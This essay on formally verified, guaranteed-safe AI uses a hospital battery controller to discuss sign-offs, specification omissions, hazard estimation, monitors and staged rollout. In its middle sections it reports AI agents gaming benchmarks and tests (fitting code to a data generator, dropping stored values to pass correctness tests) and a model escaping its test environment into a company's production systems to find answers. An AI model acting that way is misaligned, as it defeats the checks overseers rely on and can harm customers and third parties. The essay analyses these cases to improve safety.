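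The hospital can't impose the most expensive option on the company either, so if they disagree, they have to negotiate again. Until they settle it, the company could hold 16 MWh, so that the delay costs it some income but does not put patients at risk. Ammann's thesis leaves open which institutions should keep such decisions accountable and allow people to contest them. A regulator or a patients' body may need a right to object, because neither the company nor the hospital bears the whole risk.

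Each signature has to apply to an exact version of the properties, vocabulary, world model and controller. Ammann's thesis raises the related problem that people who did not produce a proof need good reason to believe that it is about the system in front of them. The company can attach a digital fingerprint of every file to the approval, so the hospital can check whether the installed controller is the one it approved.

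### What a change reopens

Repeating the whole review each time a system changes after approval would use up the hours that AI drafting saved. The team can limit the work by recording which properties depend on which definitions and assumptions.

| Change | What the team has to reopen |
|---|---|
| An engineer simplifies a formula | Nothing, if a program shows that the old and new formulas are equivalent |
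| The company retrains the controller | The proof and the approved behaviours |
| An "outage" now begins after half a second, not 2 seconds | Every property that uses the word |
| The company installs a new type of cell | The world model, the temperature limit and all proofs that rely on them |
| The hospital's need rises from 2 MW to 3 MW | The supply and reserve rules, with new signatures from both parties, since four hours now takes 12 MWh |

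Programs can do much of this. Lahiri notes that the examples TiCoder's users approve remain as tests for later versions. The battery company could likewise rerun every sequence the manager has judged and call the manager back only if a result changes. REACT links each formal requirement to its test cases, so engineers can see which tests to repeat.

A retrained controller needs careful review even after it has been proved to meet the 8 MWh requirement. The hospital may have come to rely on the old controller keeping more than 8 MWh, and the new one may not do so. The company should report such changes even when no property requires it.

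Some changes don't appear in any file. The hospital might retire its diesel generator or open a ward full of ventilators without telling the company, and every proof would still succeed. Signatures should therefore expire, perhaps after a year, so that someone has to ask the hospital again how long it can manage without power.

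## Finding the harms a specification leaves out

Suppose the company now runs the same controller at all fifty sites, the hospitals have signed, and every proof is valid. At 18:00 the electricity price jumps, and all fifty controllers react within the same second. Each battery switches from charging at 10 MW to discharging at 10 MW, so the grid has 1,000 MW more than it needs.

The surplus speeds up the grid's generators, which raises the frequency of the supply. Until other equipment responds, the frequency rises at a rate given by the standard formula fP / 2E, where f is the normal frequency, P is the surplus power and E is the energy stored in the spinning machines. If f is 50 Hz, P is 1 gigawatt and E is 100 gigawatt-seconds, the rate is 50 × 1 / (2 × 100) = 0.25 Hz per second. Two seconds after the price jump, the frequency is 50.5 Hz. If generators start disconnecting at that point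 to protect themselves, the region could have a blackout. The figures in this example are invented.

None of the forty properties forbids this. No cell exceeds 55 °C, every battery still has its 8 MWh, and each hospital gets its emergency power when the blackout begins. The team analysed one battery at a time and treated outages as events that the company can't prevent. That is reasonable for a single battery, which moves the frequency by only 0.005 Hz per second when it switches from charging to discharging, but fifty batteries acting together can cause an outage.

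### Proved systems that failed

Wi-Fi had an omission like this for more than a decade. When a device joins a protected network, the device and the access point exchange four messages to agree on a fresh encryption key. According to Cryptography Engineering's *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), He, Sundararajan and three co-authors analysed this handshake in 2005. They proved that it produces a strong, secret key even if an attacker alters and replays messages. Other researchers proved that the encryption used with the key is secure, provided that no nonce repeats. (A nonce is a number that the sender should use only once with each key. Wi-Fi uses a packet counter.)

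These proofs seem to be correct, but *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef and Piessens, 2017) showed how to break the encryption. A device starts using the key when the third message arrives, and then sends the fourth. If an attacker blocks the fourth message, the access point gets no reply and sends the third again. The device then reinstalls the same key and resets its packet counter, so it encrypts new packets with nonces it has already used. An attacker who knows what one packet contained can work out the contents of another encrypted with the same nonce.

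The attack is consistent with the 2005 proof because the key stays secret throughout. The proved properties did not limit how often a device could install a key, and the encryption proofs assumed that nonces would never repeat. Vanhoef and Piessens suggested countermeasures, then found new attacks that bypassed them. Other researchers later built a formal model in which an attacker can exploit repeated nonces. They used it to reproduce the attacks and prove that an improved set of countermeasures stops them. Formal methods could therefore handle this harm, but only after someone had thought of it.

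Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, searched for failures more systematically. They spent more than eight months on three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which keep copies of data consistent across several computers. They found 16 bugs.

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A Verdi server assumed that each request arrives in one piece, and crashed when one did not |
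| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool reported success after the prover had crashed |
| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require a server to carry out each request only once |
| Verified protocols | 0 | |

IronFleet's server carried out each request only once, although its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues switched that feature off by changing seven lines, and the altered server still passed verification. If the network duplicated a request to add one to a counter, the altered server could add two. The developers replied that they had known about the gap and did not consider the feature part of the guarantee. They added a comment to the code to make this clear.

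Only two of the 16 bugs were faults in a specification. Most of the others came from wrong assumptions about the network, the disk or the available memory, which in guaranteed-safe AI would be errors in the world model. But the count of two probably understates how much the specifications left out. Nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting code made servers crash or hang, and these failures did not violate the specifications because neither Verdi nor Chapar aimed to prove that servers keep responding.

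Fonseca and colleagues studied only three research prototypes, but they found no bugs in the protocols, which is good evidence that proofs work where they apply. They also examined known bugs in unverified systems and found many protocol errors, even in mature products. Antithesis expects that writing such a system without a formal specification would produce many orders of magnitude more bugs.

Omissions were common long before AI, even in careful, well-funded projects. In *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical, Embedded Systems* (1993), Robyn Lutz studied 387 software errors that engineers found while testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. Most of the errors that could endanger a spacecraft arose because the written requirements differed from what the spacecraft needed, or because developers misunderstood how the software interacted with the rest of the system.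 Lutz studied only errors that testing caught, so we can't tell from her data how many omissions remained after launch.

### What AI agents do with the freedom a specification leaves

An omission matters more if the system searches for better ways to reach its goal. Database Architects' *Next-Level Benchmarking Overfitting* (2026) describes GenDB-V, a database system that AI agents wrote, with a formal proof that its answers are correct for every database with a given structure. In one mode it ran a standard benchmark about three times as fast as established engines.

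Thomas Neumann, who wrote the post and works on one of those engines, found that the agents got their speed by building knowledge of the benchmark's data generator into the code. For example, the generator always puts customer number k in row k − 1, so the code goes straight to that row. The code checks that the row is the right one and falls back to a very slow search if it isn't, which keeps the answers correct and the proof valid. Neumann expects that deleting a single row could make the system drastically slower, though the post reports no test of this. In the comments, Jiale Lao, one of GenDB-V's creators, agreed that the agents had fitted the code to the generator and promised to stop them from doing so. The proof covered correct answers but not good performance on other data, which the agents gave up to gain speed.

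A better-known case involves a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. Liu, Krentsel and colleagues (2026) report in *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* that their AI pipeline made one about six times faster by no longer storing the values. The jump came after about 12 rounds without progress, and a surprised human reviewer inspected the code and found a random-number generator in the part that reads data. The benchmark computed every value from its key and a seed, so the agent kept only a 16-byte seed for each key and recomputed the value on request. The program passed every correctness test, but it would have lost a real customer's data.

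Nobody had proved anything about this program. In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) blame two gaps: the requirements did not say that the store must keep arbitrary values, and the test data did not resemble real data. They add that a proof would not have closed either gap. That is true of a proof that covers only the benchmark's values. But the tests already required each read to return the last value written, and an attempt to prove this for every possible value would have failed, because the program can't rebuild a customer's photograph from a seed. The case is therefore better evidence about tests and unrealistic world models than about proofs.

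Giving up something the specification leaves out can also be harmless. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes lean-zip, a compression program that AI agents repeatedly rewrote for speed. After every change, a proof checker confirmed that decompressing a file returns the original. The program compressed 212 MB of test files in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 for a version in Rust, but it used more memory, which the proof did not limit. Users can see how much memory a program needs and decide whether they mind, whereas a hospital can't see that its battery is helping to disturb the grid.

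### Whether haste makes omissions worse

There are four reasons to expect a hurried team to leave out more harms, or to suffer more from those it leaves out. Some of these reasons have much stronger evidence than others.

Hurried teams start with whatever is easy to formalise. Anthropic's library project did so openly, and the order of work suggested earlier for the battery does the same. The team knows at first which harms it has postponed, but they become oversights if the list gets lost or a customer never sees it. Keles wants people to stop using the phrase "formally verified software" and to name the properties and assumptions every time.

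AI models may also share blind spots. Repeated drafts from a single model often shared a translation mistake, but nobody has shown that different models miss the same hazards. Krentsel and colleagues argue that AI reviewers that receive the same incomplete documents can overlook the same omissions, however many reviewers there are. They did not measure this, but it is plausible. For example, if ten models each read a description of one battery, they are all unlikely to identify hazards that arise only with fifty.

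The claim that a finished proof discourages further search has the least support. The Wi-Fi attack came 12 years after the proof, but that doesn't show the proof discouraged anyone from looking. Proofs can also attract scrutiny. Fonseca and colleagues chose their three systems because other researchers had verified them.

The best-supported reason is that a capable system exploits whatever nobody has constrained. Besides the databases, Krentsel and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model taking a cybersecurity test broke out of its test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in search of the test's answers. They also describe an optimiser that was supposed to balance the load between parts of an AI model and improved its score by sending no work to some of them. All these cases involve software, so it is an inference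 that a battery controller would behave similarly. The inference is reasonable because such behaviour requires no malice, only a search for profit among the actions that the properties allow. However, this makes each omission more harmful without making omissions more frequent.

None of these studies compares a fast team with a slow one on the same system. The Wi-Fi and spacecraft cases show that slow teams leave things out too.

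AI can also look for harms that a specification leaves out. In Liu and colleagues' pipeline, an AI auditor inspects the program every few rounds for tricks like the recomputed values and writes new tests to block them. The time saved by AI drafting could also go toward searching for hazards. With the earlier figures, AI drafting saves 9.5 hours per property, or 19,000 hours for 2,000 properties. A tenth of that would give each of the company's fifty sites 38 extra hours of analysis.

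Fast attempts can reveal omissions as well. In another of Liu and colleagues' runs, the specification allowed 8 GB of memory. The program used all of it while idle and ran out within 30 seconds of starting work. They added a requirement to leave some memory free, and the next program complied. A software team can learn this way because a crash in a test does almost no harm. The battery company can do the same in simulation, but a simulation of one battery will never show a problem that requires fifty. Working fast does the most harm when a team uses all the time it saves to finish earlier and none to search for omissions.

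### The part of the risk that a proof does not reduce

A simple bound shows how much omissions matter:

P(harm) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ + P(unlisted harm) + P(world model wrong)

Each p is the upper limit the verifier has proved on the probability of one listed harm, assuming the world model is right. If any harm occurs, then the world model was wrong, a listed harm occurred although the model was right, or an unlisted harm occurred. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, even when the events are related.

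Suppose the battery has forty listed harms and the verifier limits the probability of each to 1 in 100,000 per year, for a total of at most 0.0004 per year. The other starting figures in this table are guesses.

| Case | Listed harms | Unlisted harms | World model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.0004 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0304 |
| Proofs ten times tighter | 0.00004 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03004 |
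| Half the unlisted risk removed | 0.0004 | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.0254 |
| Monitoring prevents harm from three quarters of model errors | 0.0004 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.0154 |

Making every proof ten times tighter lowers the total by about 1%. Finding and preventing half of the unlisted risk lowers it by 16%, and good monitoring halves the total. The proof doesn't change the second and third terms, which have to be estimated from other sources, such as incident records, measurements and expert judgement. A company that quotes only the first term to a hospital would understate its own estimate of the total by a factor of 76.

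The bound overstates the risk by counting every error in the world model as a harm, when many errors do no damage. It also understates the risk by assuming that the verifier works and that each property prevents the harm listed beside it. Three of the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found were in verification tools. If a property is too weak, part of the harm it was meant to prevent belongs in the second term.

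The second and third terms can be zero in a small enough world. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers. It has only 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, and everyone agrees on the right answer for each. Even there, the certainty applies only to the arithmetic, not to, say, how hot the circuit gets.

### Estimating how many hazards are missing

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and counting the marked fish in a second catch. A team can use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of hazards.

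Suppose two teams analyse the battery separately. The first lists 40 hazards, the second lists 35, and 28 are on both lists. The second team therefore found 28 of the first team's 40, or 70%. If it found 70% of all the hazards, then its 35 are 70% of the total, which makes the total 50:

40 × 35 / 28 = 50

Together the teams have 40 + 35 − 28 = 47 different hazards, so about 3 of the estimated 50 are on neither list. Chance alone makes this estimate uncertain. A standard calculation puts the total between about 47 and 54, so between zero and seven hazards may be missing.

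The method assumes that the teams work independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. Shared blind spots break both assumptions and make the estimate too low. Suppose there are another 20 hazards that arise only when many batteries act together, and neither team considered more than one battery. Their lists and the estimate of 50 would stay the same, but the real total would be 70, with 23 missing.

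Copying makes the lists look even more complete. Suppose both teams start from the same AI-written list and each ends up with 38 hazards, 36 of them shared. The estimate is 38 × 38 / 36, or about 40, and the two lists together contain 40, so nothing seems to be missing. If the real total is 50, these teams have missed 10 hazards, while the independent teams missed 3. The teams should finish their lists before they see each other's, and if they use AI, they should use different models and different source material.

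The estimate can also be too high if the teams know about different things. A team of electricians and a team of nurses, for example, will list few of the same hazards. Someone also has to decide when two descriptions refer to the same hazard. If two of the 28 matches are mistaken, correcting them raises the estimate to 54, with 5 missing.

A low estimate is therefore weak evidence that the list is complete, but a high one is a good reason to keep looking. Neither estimate gives the probability of an unlisted harm, because a scratched casing and a regional blackout each count as one hazard.

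### Searching for what is missing

The quickest remedy is to trace each hazard to a property. The team lists all 47 hazards in a table and writes beside each one the property that prevents it, or why there is none. At ten minutes per hazard, this takes about eight hours. It catches hazards that someone found and someone else later lost, for example when two requirements were merged into one sentence. It also keeps postponed harms on the list. If one of the teams had written "many batteries respond to the same price", the table would have shown an empty space beside it, but tracing can't find a hazard that nobody wrote down.

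To find harms the specification leaves out, the company can ask outsiders to try to find a controller that satisfies every property but still does something stakeholders would reject. Krentsel and colleagues recommend the same kind of adversarial review for software.

Parts of the search can be automated. Fonseca and colleagues wrote a mutation tool that disables random pieces of a verified program. The tool took 18 attempts on average to switch off IronFleet's protection against duplicated requests by changing one function, and 8,015 by changing another, because several changes had to match. An AI model could probably choose its changes better. For the battery, the model could search for the most profitable controllers that the properties allow and show people what those controllers do.

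The searchers' materials matter as much as their skill. A searcher who has only a model of one battery can't discover a problem with the grid's frequency. The company should give some searchers a model with fifty batteries and others only ten years of the grid operator's incident reports. Fonseca and colleagues advise that tests of a specification should come from people who did not write it. The grid operator's engineers would be the best choice here, because sudden changes in supply are their daily concern.

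Once someone has found the harm, a conservative property can prevent most of it without a model of the grid:

G(not supplying the hospital → power changes by at most 1 MW per minute)

A battery then takes 20 minutes to go from charging at 10 MW to discharging at 10 MW. Fifty batteries together change the grid's balance by at most 50 MW per minute, which gives other generators time to adjust. The company loses some income at the start of each price peak. The temperature cut-off needs an exception because it stops all current at once. A hot afternoon could trigger it at many sites together. The property also doesn't limit other companies' batteries that respond to the same price. Only the grid operator or a regulator can set a limit for all of them.

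### Limiting the damage from harms nobody found

Searches will miss some harms, so the company also needs protection that does not depend on predicting them, such as a run-time monitor with a backup controller. Krentsel and colleagues recommend a monitor for every important assumption, each with a response that engineers have decided in advance.

They also warn that monitors based on the same documents as the specification can have the same omissions. The battery's monitor measures temperature and stored energy, and both stay normal while the frequency climbs. The company therefore needs some measurements that no property requires. A frequency meter at each site, for example, would detect this problem and many other ways the battery and the grid could disturb each other.

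The response has to be quick. In the example, the frequency reaches its limit in two seconds, so a monitor that takes one reading a minute would be too slow, and so would a person in a control room.

The monitors' response can also do damage. Suppose all fifty monitors detect the high frequency and stop the batteries' discharge at the same instant. The grid loses 500 MW of supply, and it may be short of power if other generators have already reduced their output to offset the surplus. The backup controller should reduce power smoothly, and different sites should start at slightly different times. It must also keep supplying any hospital that has lost its grid connection. The backup controller therefore needs its own specification, which can also have omissions, although a simple controller is easier to analyse than a neural network.

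The other protection is to introduce the system gradually. Krentsel and colleagues suggest four stages for software. Engineers first replay recorded data through the new system, then run it alongside the real one without letting it act, then give it to a small group of users, and finally extend it step by step, with a tested way to return to the old system. The battery company could start with one site and expand to five, fifteen and fifty.

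| Batteries switching together | Change in power | Rate of change in frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 MW | 0.005 Hz per second |
| 5 | 100 MW | 0.025 Hz per second |
| 15 | 300 MW | 0.075 Hz per second |
| 50 | 1,000 MW | 0.25 Hz per second |

One battery's effect would be lost among the grid's ordinary fluctuations, but with fifteen, an engineer who compared the batteries' actions with the grid's frequency could see a jump at every price change, well before the jumps became dangerous. The batteries' individual records would not reveal the problem, because each would show a battery working perfectly.

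A trouble-free trial is poor evidence about rare harms. Five batteries running for six months provide only 2.5 battery-years. To be 95% confident that serious incidents happen less than once in 100 battery-years, the company would need about 300 battery-years without one, or six years with all fifty batteries. A small trial helps mainly because fewer patients depend on the system while its faults are still unknown, and it helps more if the hospitals in the trial keep their diesel generators.

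How long each stage should last depends on which harms the specification might have left out. Prices change every day, so two weeks at fifteen sites would be enough to reveal the frequency problem. A fault that appears only when the cells are hot and the grid fails could stay hidden until the first summer outage. A company that expands from one site to fifty between October and April will have all fifty hospitals connected by then.
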